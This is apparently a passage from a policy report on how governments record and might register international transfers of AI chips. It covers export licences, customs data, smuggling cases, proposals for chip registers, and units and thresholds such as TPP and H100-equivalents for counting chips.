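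The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. BIS will therefore learn about chips that an American company sends to its own data centre in Malaysia. The UN's rule about title and control would leave out such shipments.

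Ordinary sales to buyers in countries such as Germany and Japan still need no licence. American licence records are therefore most complete for destinations the US government distrusts and much less complete for its allies, which is roughly the opposite of the pattern in the UN arms register.

### What factories and exporters report

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also collects some figures outside the licensing process, under the part of the US export regulations titled *Special Reporting and Notification*. Since 2025, factories that make advanced AI chips for certain designers have had to file quarterly reports listing each product and the number sold. The reports are due within 30 days of the quarter's end, so the oldest sale in a report is about four months old by the deadline, compared with up to seventeen months for the Register.

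These factory reports are incomplete because factories can leave out designers on BIS's approved list, which includes Nvidia and AMD, the two largest sellers of AI chips. BIS wanted to watch smaller designers that might be acting for Chinese buyers. The reports also list the designer as the buyer, and the designer may then sell the chips to a customer in another country.

Under an older US rule, companies that export powerful computers to certain countries must report the buyer and each computer's model and serial number by the end of the following month. The rule's performance measure predates AI chips, so the reports don't provide a list of them, but American companies have already had to report computer exports in about as much detail as a serial-number register would require.

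Under the same regulations, BIS took the recipient countries and quantities for its part of the American submission to the UN arms register from the electronic declarations that exporters file when goods leave the country, so companies didn't have to fill in another form. This procedure was still in the regulations as of March 2026, two months after President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from the Register.

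BIS could probably count AI chips in much the same way, because exporters also put an export-control code on their declarations for AI chips. The count would include H200s that go through American laboratories on their way to China, but not chips that go straight from Taiwan to a data centre in Europe, because no one files an American export declaration for them.

### Customs statistics and company accounts

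Customs agencies record almost all legal trade between countries, and most publish the totals. They classify goods with an international system of six-digit codes, which individual countries can subdivide. None of the six-digit codes is specific to AI chips. A bare processor generally goes under the code for processors and controllers, which also covers the chips in cars and washing machines. Once mounted on a circuit board, it may count as a computer part. A finished server has another code, which also covers servers without AI chips.

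Countries usually publish the value of this trade, and often its weight or the number of items, but a server with eight AI chips counts as one item. A sudden jump in a country's server imports from Taiwan may well mean that someone is building AI data centres in that country, but it doesn't show how many chips they bought. The League of Nations' arms yearbooks had the same weakness.

Governments could solve part of this by agreeing on one code for AI chips and another for servers that contain them. Customs officers would still have to rely on the exporter's declaration unless they opened the box.

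Chipmakers' accounts are easier to interpret in one respect, because a large share of Nvidia's revenue comes from AI chips. But they can assign revenue to the country where a customer is billed, which may not be where the chips go. In its accounts for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to Singapore on the basis of billing addresses, while shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue. Many customers handled their invoices there and had the products sent elsewhere. As a measure of Singapore's imports, the revenue figure would be at least nine times too high.

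### Deals between governments

Governments sometimes choose to announce the size of a sale. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department said it had authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The announcement identified the buyers, the quantity and the type of chip, which is more than many states tell the UN about their missiles. It said both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

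However, the figures are maximums, and neither company has to buy the full amount. The wording "the equivalent of" also allows for a different number of other chips. Governments choose which agreements to publicise, so adding up their announcements would give a poor estimate of the trade.

Some of the countries that chips pass through have begun to keep their own records. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring companies to get a permit and give at least 30 days' notice before exporting, transhipping or transiting American AI chips. Malaysian officials can therefore see declared shipments leaving the country, which American officials might otherwise learn about only from an investigation. But the permits don't show how many chips arrived and stayed.

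### What smuggling cases reveal

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Their evidence was incomplete and mostly indirect, but even 10,000 chips would matter to a rival trying to judge what AI models China could train.

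Criminal cases offer firmer evidence about particular shipments. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, the Russian state news agency Sputnik reported, citing NBC. In 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that a minister valued at $390 million. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and investigators were trying to find out whether Malaysia was their final destination.

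The largest sum in public reports involves Megaspeed, which Johnson describes as a Chinese company. It reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. This is weaker evidence of smuggling than the American charges, because the $12 billion covers all the deals and nobody has established how many of the chips, if any, were diverted.

The cases can't be added up to give a national total because they are expressed in dollars, may overlap and include allegations that no court has tested. But they do show that the records can end with the first sale. When a company in Singapore buys servers openly, the seller has an invoice and customs officers in both countries may have matching declarations. Those records remain accurate even if the buyer then sends the servers to China under a false description. A register that compared exporters' and importers'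 reports would confirm the sale to Singapore but would not reveal the shipment to China.

American officials have limited power to fill this gap. Before the 2024 US election, the research group Convergence Analysis found that the US government had required American organisations to report transfers of sensitive goods, but had no precedent for requiring reports of transfers between foreign organisations. The group also considered BIS badly underfunded. The November 2026 rule requires some foreign owners to get a licence if they start serving Chinese customers, but an owner who intends to smuggle chips is unlikely to apply.

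### Bills to locate chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some way of detecting whether exported chips had reached a forbidden destination. The Commerce Department would choose the method, which could be a location signal from the chip, an inspection of the data centre or a statement from the data centre's owner.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said Nvidia never put this in writing. Some of the companies lobbying for the bill sell location technology, so they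 also have a commercial interest in the outcome.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. This is a sensible objection to relying on inspections alone, though the department could choose location signals instead.

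As of early December 2026, the bill was not law. Congress was negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, and a final text was due that month. The committee's version gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so exporters might not have to comply until late 2027.

### Who can see the records

No government appears to publish regular figures for AI chip transfers by destination and number. The Commerce Department's announcement about G42 and Humain came close, but it covered only what those two buyers were allowed to buy, not what was delivered. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, so even Congress had to ask Kessler how many H200s had gone to China.

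| Record | What it counts | Who sees it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export licences | Chips that a buyer may receive | US agencies | Sales that need no licence, and whether approved chips arrived |
| US export declarations | Goods leaving the United States, with quantity and destination | US agencies; the public sees totals for broad product codes | Chips shipped directly between other countries |
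| Factory reports to BIS | Chips sold to certain designers each quarter | BIS | Chips for approved designers such as Nvidia, and the final buyer |
| Chinese import licences | H200s that China has approved for import | Chinese agencies | Smuggled chips, domestic chips and chips rented abroad |
| Malaysian permits | American AI chips leaving or passing through Malaysia | Malaysian agencies | Chips that stay in Malaysia and undeclared exports |
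| Published customs statistics | Value, and often quantity, of broad classes of goods | Anyone | AI chips as a separate product |
| Chipmakers' accounts | Revenue by region | Anyone | Number of chips and often where they went |
| Government announcements | The most that selected buyers may purchase | Anyone | Deliveries and unannounced sales |
| Smuggling prosecutions | Alleged diversions, usually by value | Anyone | Smuggling that nobody has detected |

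## Proposals for an international register of AI chips (2023 to 2026)

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed international registers that would go further than export-control records, usually by tracking each chip from manufacture to destruction. They modelled these mainly on nuclear and chemical arms control, in which inspectors check what states declare. There is little sign that they drew on the UN Register, although it covers a similar trade and requires much less of states.

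### From keeping accounts to approving sales

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether AI developers were reporting all their large training runs. Inspectors would need a directory of chip owners, because a developer could otherwise train a model on chips that nobody knew it had. The same year, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed tracking chips to stop buyers from passing them on illegally.

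*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes what states might have to report under a treaty that relied on chip records. Each state would give an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of each of its cutting-edge AI chips. States would also report the machines that make such chips. Baker called the scheme "not a policy suggestion" and meant it to show that inspectors could adapt methods from nuclear arms control.

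Sastry and colleagues instead outline a system in which the companies that produce, sell and resell chips would have to report each transfer to a ledger. Auditors would use the ledger to identify who was responsible for missing chips. The co-authors disagreed about which of their policy options, if any, were desirable. *OHGOOD*, an essay on an online forum, proposes that an international non-profit body keep the register and make it public by default.

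*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) set out a gradual version for the United States and its allies. It could start with reports from just six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The allies could also share limited totals for the data centres and cloud computing in their territory. Random audits would follow, and then security features built into new chips. In the last phase, the allies would refuse to sell the best chips to countries that did not accept international oversight of AI development.

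Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposed two records in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. In a global supply registry, chipmakers would report how many AI chips they produced and where they sold them. A database would record the owner, location and declared use of each chip after it left the factory. The group wants governments to be able to pause the training of dangerous AI models, and thinks voluntary measures would not be enough for that.

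*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains the most demanding proposal. Under its draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans. Within 120 days, each party would submit a register of every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity, networking and, where available, serial numbers. Parties would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, even within their own borders, and wait for the coalition's technical body to approve it.

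This is closer to a licensing system than to the UN Register, which records deliveries only after they have happened. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

| Scheme | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | Voluntary or binding | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Register | States | Yearly totals by category and partner country | The UN, which publishes it | Voluntary | Readers can compare exporters' and importers' reports |
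| Baker | States | Each chip and its location, plus chip-making machines | An international organisation | Binding | Inspections, cameras and factory monitoring |
| Sastry and colleagues | Companies | Each transfer, possibly by single chip | A ledger whose keeper is left open | Binding | Audits |
| Belfield | Six companies at first | Transfers, possibly by single chip | The United States and its allies | Part of a binding agreement in the end | Random audits from the second phase |
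| Al Ramiah and colleagues, supply registry | Chipmakers and suppliers | Production volumes, specifications and sales | An international body, for use by national regulators | Binding | Regular and surprise audits |
| Scher and colleagues | States | Every cluster above the limit, with serial numbers where available | The coalition's technical body | Binding | Inspections, and approval of each transfer |

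The supply registry is the closest to the UN Register in content because it would record quantities and destinations. But it would also cover chips that never leave the country that made them, and arms producers have mostly kept the equivalent information about weapons out of the UN Register.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates chip registries as feasible in the near term, partly because few factories can make advanced chips. It is harder to determine how much of this record-keeping governments need and how much they would accept.

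### Following one chip

In a serial-number register, the manufacturer would give each chip an identifier at the factory and report it. Ordinary serial numbers would be a start, but a smuggler might remove or copy them. Sastry and colleagues mention a more secure possibility, which is to identify each chip by its unique physical features. They say nobody has yet settled how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip.

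The manufacturer might sell the chip to a server maker, which sells the finished server to a cloud provider. If the buyer and the seller both confirmed each sale, the register would always show one responsible owner. Belfield proposes holding the last registered owner responsible for a missing chip, which would give every company in the chain a reason to be careful about its customers.

Once chips are in a data centre, inspectors can pick identifiers at random from the register and ask to see the matching chips. An operator who had secretly sold some of them might claim to have just shipped them elsewhere. To address this, Baker proposes requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum period before sending it on.

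New chips could also help confirm their location. Computers at known places would send a chip a coded message and time its reply, which would arrive late if the chip was further away than its owner had reported. But Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

Under the draft treaty, an owner could remove a chip from the list only after officials had overseen and certified its destruction. Until then, even a broken chip would count as a working one. Without this rule, a government could report that it had scrapped 10,000 chips and go on using them.

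Even a perfect register of AI chips would show who owned each chip but not who was renting it or for what purpose. Governments would need separate reports from cloud providers to find that out.

### What yearly totals would miss

Yearly totals would not reveal smuggling after the first sale. If a company in country B imported 10,000 chips and secretly sent 3,000 of them to country C, the exporter's and importer's reports would still match at 10,000.

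With serial numbers, inspectors in B could find the gap quickly. If a share *s* of the registered chips is missing, a random sample of *n* will include at least one missing chip with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. Here *s* is 30 percent, so checking seven chips gives a 92 percent chance of finding one missing. If only 100 of the 10,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need to check about 230 for a 90 percent chance.

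The sample size depends on the share of chips that is missing. Baker considered an extreme case in which a violation required only 10,000 of the world's 2.5 billion AI chips. Inspectors would have to examine about 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting it. Baker's rough estimates suggest that, relative to the size of the world economy, inspecting chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspections or less, allowing for an error of up to a factor of ten.

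Sampling from a register can't reveal chips that nobody registered. To find them, Baker suggests putting instruments on chip-making machines, checking what materials factories buy and monitoring everything that leaves the site. Sastry and colleagues think large-scale secret production is unlikely because advanced chips are so hard to make. That is fairly reassuring about a new, hidden factory, but less so about an existing one in a country whose government wants to understate its output, since that government could help hide the difference.

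### Whether to start with totals

A register of yearly totals would be much easier to set up. The UN expected to need only a few extra staff for the arms register. For chips, Convergence Analysis thought the US government would have to deal with only two or three American companies. Following later sales between foreign owners would require a large expansion of American legal powers, which the group expected US allies to resist. A register of first sales would avoid that dispute.

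Governments can also collect totals for the chips already in their territory. A US executive order of October 2023, described by Sastry and colleagues and since revoked, required companies to tell the government the location and total computing power of their large clusters. It is unclear whether any governments have begun sharing such figures with other countries.

A register of totals would not need inspectors. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, without new technology. The difficulty is political, because governments would have to let them in. A government that refused inspections might still be willing to report its totals on a one-page form.

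Even rough totals could be useful. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of the Soviet missile force created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. Sastry and colleagues worry that secrecy about computing could have a similar effect. They add that openness can sometimes make a race worse, a point the UN's experts made about arms in 1991.

Supporters of starting small can point to nuclear arms control. Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems had followed weaker ones. International inspections covered only research reactors before they covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones.

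A limited register may not grow stronger over time. States never carried out most of the expansion of the UN Register that they promised in 1991. Nuclear inspections grew stronger partly because policymakers were alarmed that Iraq had come close to building nuclear weapons in spite of them. A register of chip totals might never produce a similar shock, because without inspectors a government could leave out thousands of chips and might not be found out.

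The main argument against starting with totals is that an official figure can look precise and still be wrong. A rival that trusted a wrong figure would be worse off than one that had no figure and stayed cautious. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that AI developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside verification, and the same applies to governments' reports.

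Careful accounting doesn't by itself reveal what states leave out of their declarations. Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under international safeguards, but the original inspection system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities. In three of the four countries where inspectors investigated such facilities, they did so mainly because of tips from national intelligence agencies.

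Intelligence agencies could also provide a rough check on chip totals. Scher and colleagues think it would be easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably feasible to find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A state would struggle to hide its largest sites, but it could spread its chips over many small ones. Scher and Thiergart expect better distributed training methods to let many data centres work as one, which is partly why they prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings.

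How much undercounting matters depends on what governments would use the figures for. If they wanted to estimate a rival's computing power, a total 10 percent too low would still improve on guesswork. If they had agreed to limit the training of AI models, the missing chips would be the ones most likely to be used to break the agreement, so governments would also need serial numbers and inspections. A register of totals seems a sensible start for the first purpose, provided nobody treats it as proof of compliance with a limit.

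### Privacy, trade secrets and targets

Sastry and colleagues warn that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip register, and ask whether it could leave out small owners. Such an exemption should be possible. Belfield cites an estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips is a state-of-the-art AI chip, and very few individuals own more than 16 H100s. Sastry and colleagues also note that governments already track many private transactions. American businesses, for example, must report cash payments of more than $10,000.

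Companies have more to lose, because a record of every sale would show a chipmaker's customers and how fast each was expanding. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator's data on how much computing companies use would be a "uniquely attractive target" for spies, and that staff could take what they learned to a competitor. A register of owners would be less sensitive but still worth stealing. Yearly totals would reveal less, except where a few companies own most of the chips.

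An attacker could use a register of chip serial numbers and locations to choose targets. Scher and colleagues want states to gather their chips in fewer places, partly so that other parties could disable the chips if a state kept breaking the agreement. This would make the treaty easier to enforce but would also give defence ministries good reason to oppose it.

Baker replies that states have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all of them disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The comparison works well for the largest data centres, which rivals can find anyway, but less well for computers belonging to armed forces and intelligence agencies. The draft treaty would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, although Scher and colleagues concede that other parties might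 consider this unfair.

### Which countries would belong

Belfield's allied registry would need only a few governments to participate actively, including the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. But it would not record the chips that Chinese companies make for Chinese buyers. Belfield also expects critics to compare the registry to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which divides states into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. The allies' main leverage would be access to their chips, but Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

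Scher and colleagues would bring China into the coalition by giving it and the United States a veto over the coalition's decisions. To get around the dispute over Taiwan's status, they suggest that its chip factories could be inspected under an arrangement like the one it has for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said that it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A register of totals could use a similar arrangement to avoid the gap that opened in the UN Register when the United States stopped listing its arms sales to Taiwan.

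Other critics reject AI arms control altogether, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They observe that the United States and China are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. Governments that see AI this way are unlikely to let a foreign body approve their chip purchases, but they might still exchange yearly totals, which would not limit what they could buy.

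## Units and thresholds for reporting AI chip transfers

Governments that wanted to exchange yearly totals of AI chips would first have to agree on what to add up. On the UN arms form, countries report the number of items, and a tank counts as one tank whatever its age. AI chips vary much more. Two of the models Nvidia sold in 2025 differed about twenty-fivefold in computing power, so the same number of chips could represent very different amounts of computing power. Governments would also need rules on which chips to include and when a chip counts as transferred between countries.

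### Ways to measure a shipment

The simplest unit is the number of chips of each model. An official can copy it from an invoice, and a reader who knows the model's specifications can work out the other technical measures from it.

Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in US export rules, combines the speed of a chip's arithmetic with the length of the numbers it handles. Scher and colleagues give the formula:

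TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. These steps make up most of the computation in AI models. The formula multiplies by 2 because engineers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies, so doing twice as many steps on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. An H100 can do 494.5 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The formula excludes the higher speeds that makers advertise for data in which many of the numbers are zero.

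A chip's value in H100-equivalents is its TPP divided by 15,824, the TPP of an H100. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip it designed for China, has a TPP of 2,368, so it counts as 0.15 of an H100.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can exchange data with the memory beside it. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* gives the US definition, which counts all traffic between the chip and that memory. By this measure, the H20 outperforms the H100, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35.

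Power is the electricity a chip draws at full load, up to about 700 watts for an H100 and 400 for an H20. Outsiders can roughly check a large data centre's power use because it needs visible cooling equipment and a big grid connection. But measuring by power would understate the computing capacity of a country that bought more efficient chips.

The Arms Trade Treaty lets governments report the value of transfers, meaning the price paid, instead of the number of items. Value is a poor measure of computing power because prices depend on scarcity and bargaining. If Nvidia raised its prices to cover the 25 percent fee on its H200 sales to China, the reported value would rise even if the number of chips stayed the same.

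Suppose a country imports 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s.

| Measure | 10,000 H100s | 30,000 H20s | Total | Total restated as H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | – |
| Total processing performance | 158.2 million | 71.0 million | 229.3 million | about 14,500 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 33,500 | 120,000 | 153,500 | about 45,800 |
| Power at full load (megawatts) | 7 | 12 | 19 | about 27,100 |

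The H20s make up 31 percent of this shipment by processing performance and 78 percent by memory bandwidth. Descriptions of one chip as several times "more powerful" than another usually refer to processing alone. The online essay *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* describes the H200 as six times as powerful as the H20. That is about right for processing, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times as high.

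### Why training and running models rank chips differently

A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. During training, it processes large batches of text at once and uses each number many times after fetching it, so its arithmetic speed usually determines how fast it runs. When it runs a model for one user, it produces one word or part of a word at a time and has to read nearly the whole model from memory each time.

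A model with 30 billion internal values, each stored in two bytes, takes up 60 gigabytes. To produce one word, a chip must read all the values, which takes about 18 milliseconds on an H100 and 15 on an H20. The arithmetic requires two operations per value, which take about 0.06 milliseconds on the H100 and 0.4 on the H20. Both chips spend nearly all their time reading, so the H20 produces text about a fifth faster.

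The operator can also serve many users from a single reading of the memory. At about 37 users, the H20's arithmetic takes as long as its reading, and adding more users no longer increases its total output. The H100 reaches that point at about 295 users, when it produces 6.7 times the H20's maximum output. Real services fall somewhere in between, because the chip also has to read a growing record of each user's conversation.

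A rival that wanted to know what models the importing country could train would therefore use the figure of 14,500. The relevant figure for how widely the country could use its models could be as high as 45,800, depending on the models and how the operators ran them.

### Newer chips and a Chinese one

The table below adds four chips. The figures for the H200 and AMD's MI325X come from *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by Introl, a company that installs data-centre equipment. The other figures are derived from the makers' published specifications. The B300 is the processor in the GB300 systems that the United States approved for G42 and Humain. The Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend 910C.

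| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 3.2 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6.0 | 1.31 | 1.79 |
| Nvidia B300 | 60,000 | 8.0 | 3.79 | 2.39 |

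The H100 and H200 do arithmetic at the same speed. Their TPPs differ by eight only because Introl started from a less rounded speed. The difference is trivial, but exporters and importers who each calculated TPP themselves would constantly produce small mismatches like this. The UN could prevent them by publishing one table of TPP values for everyone to use.

The B300's total processing performance (TPP) is 60,000 when calculated from its 4-bit speed, but only about 40,000 from its 16-bit speed. American rules use the highest figure as the chip's TPP. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824. These are the same for an H100, but a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s by 16-bit speed and 3.8 by TPP.

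Even the number of chips can be ambiguous. Nvidia's GB300 module contains two B300s and a general-purpose processor. The United States approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 "GB300" chips for each company. That limit is about 133,000 H100-equivalents if "GB300" means one B300, and about 265,000 if it means the module.

### How an earlier unit went out of date

Export officials faced similar problems with ordinary computers. For more than a decade, the United States measured them in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why the government dropped this unit. Cheap processors had become good at calculations on short numbers, which they used for sound and video, and counting those calculations overstated their scientific computing ability by up to a factor of two.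 The old formula also arguably understated the performance of specialised supercomputers, which mattered more to national security.

The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only arithmetic on long numbers. It multiplies the speed of specialised vector processors by 0.9 and of other processors by 0.3. This solved the problem of 2006, but AI chips mostly do arithmetic on short numbers, so the newer unit leaves out most of the computing performance that makes them valuable.

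Officials had also considered counting processors, or adding memory and connection speeds to the formula. They rejected these alternatives because of problems with definitions or because companies would have had to disclose more confidential data. The confidentiality objection is weaker now. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required companies seeking case-by-case review of sales to China to state each chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, connection speed and peak power.

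TPP will probably go out of date too, and if a register held only TPP totals, nobody could convert them into a better unit. With the number of chips of each model on record, UN staff could recalculate every past year in an afternoon. This is the best reason to make those counts the basic entry and calculate everything else from them.

Some governments would refuse to name models, as several did with missiles. They could instead report two totals for each partner country, one for TPP and one for memory bandwidth. But a reader who knew that a shipment contained only H100s and H20s could work out the number of each from these totals. For example, a total TPP of 229.28 million and a total bandwidth of 153,500 terabytes per second fit only 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. With three or more models, the totals would usually fit many combinations, so the exact mix would stay private.

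### Which chips should count

Al Ramiah and colleagues say the first step in building a registry is to define a high-performance AI chip. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they leave the precise definition to an annex.

A fixed limit is the easiest rule to write. The main American one, described in the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. A second test covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 that also have a lot of computing power for their area. Officials chose 4,800 in 2022, just below the 4,992 of Nvidia's A100, a leading data-centre chip from 2020.

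The H100's TPP was more than three times the limit, and the B300's is 12.5 times the limit. Nvidia's January 2026 specifications for Rubin, the generation after the B300, imply a TPP of at least 140,000, or 29 times the limit. Some consumer products also exceed it. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 6,700. A register with this limit would soon include large numbers of gaming cards but omit the H20, which is well suited to running AI models.

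Governments could let the limit rise each year. Starting from 4,800 in 2022, an annual increase of 40 percent would bring it to about 18,400 in 2026. That is slower than the leading chips have improved, but it would already exclude the H200, which American and Chinese officials spent much of 2026 deciding whether to allow to be sold to China. Excluded chips would still work, yet a country could import 100,000 H200s in 2026 without anyone having to report them.

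| Chip | Counts under a fixed limit of 4,800? | Counts under a limit rising 40 percent a year, in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | No | No |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming) | Yes | No |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H200 | Yes | No |
| AMD MI325X | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | Yes | Yes |

A named list avoids both problems because it can include the H20 and leave out the gaming card. Officials also find it easier to check a model name than a performance calculation. But the list doesn't cover new chips until someone updates it, and a manufacturer could change a product slightly and sell it under a new name.

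American rules already combine lists with numerical limits. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced a vague clause, which covered any other item that met its performance limits, with named categories of goods containing chips that meet those limits. Its January 2026 rule sets limits of a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes per second, and names the H200 and the MI325X as examples that qualify. The MI325X is only 1 percent below the TPP limit, so a small redesign could put it over.

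A chip register could similarly combine a named list with technical thresholds. States would report every chip on the list, as well as any unlisted chip sold for data centres that had a TPP of at least 4,800 or a memory bandwidth of at least 2 terabytes per second. These thresholds would cover new chips until they were added to the list, and the bandwidth threshold would cover any that resembled the H20. The data-centre condition is open to abuse because people also use gaming cards for AI, but without it, gaming cards would far outnumber the other chips reported.

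### Better algorithms and slow reviews

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year, because developers find better methods. At that rate, after three years 1,000 H100-equivalents could train a model that once required 27,000. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, may have cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

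Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most their draft treaty would allow for training a model. At the same efficiency, the imported shipment of 14,500 H100-equivalents would take about 19 hours. If the threefold trend held for three years, the same chips could then train a model of the same ability in about 43 minutes.

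Better chips are a reason to raise a reporting threshold, so that it doesn't cover ordinary products, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because fewer chips can do the same work. Scher and colleagues need to resolve this conflict because their treaty is meant to stop dangerous training. They point out that if research continued, the smallest cluster inspectors must watch would shrink threefold a year, until inspectors had to watch consumer computers too. This is one reason they also want to restrict research.

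A register that only records trade doesn't need a threshold for how much computing is dangerous, so its figures could leave out algorithmic progress. Nobody can measure that progress precisely, and companies keep many of their methods secret, so any total adjusted for it would depend partly on judgment. Readers would have to remember that 14,500 H100-equivalents may let their owner do far more in 2029 than in 2026.

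A review every three years, as in the UN Register, would be too slow for the list of chips. Between the H100's launch in 2022 and the B300's in 2025, the TPP of Nvidia's leading chip rose 3.8-fold. With a 27-fold improvement in algorithms as well, the same number of leading chips could achieve roughly a hundred times as much at the end of a review cycle as at the start. This estimate is on the high side because it uses the B300's 4-bit figure.

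Export-control officials have sometimes worked faster. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, and it had 40 members in 2006. The 2006 rule records that members received a proposal for a new computer limit in April 2005 and agreed on it that December. The United States put it into force in April 2006. Members set one related limit using manufacturers' projections of the processors they would be making by the end of 2007. They still had to keep raising the main limit, and vLex's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*, a copy of a later American rule, records another increase.

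Frequent changes to the thresholds increase the risk that officials will miss a related figure. The US limit for computers rose from 260 to 2,000 million operations per second in 1998 and several more times after that. A related figure of 500 elsewhere in the regulations stayed the same because, as BIS later admitted, officials repeatedly overlooked it. Keeping every number in one annex would reduce this risk. Technical staff could revise the annex once a year, and the expert group could decide at its meetings every three years what kinds of equipment belong in the register.

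### The smallest transfer worth reporting

The UN Register has no minimum quantity, so the transfer of even one tank is reportable. A minimum makes more sense for chips, because universities and small companies buy a few at a time and reporting those purchases would reveal little.

Thresholds in existing proposals and rules differ widely. The draft treaty's limit for a cluster is 16 H100-equivalents, or about $500,000 worth of chips. The American rule on rented computing applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, or about $24 million worth at the same price per H100. The table shows how many chips of each type reach these limits. It also adds a memory-bandwidth limit of 2,500 terabytes per second, which is equivalent to about as many H100s as the American threshold.

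| Chip | 16 H100-equivalents by TPP | TPP of 12 million | 2,500 terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 | 759 | 747 |
| Nvidia H20 | 107 | 5,068 | 625 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 22 | 998 | 782 |
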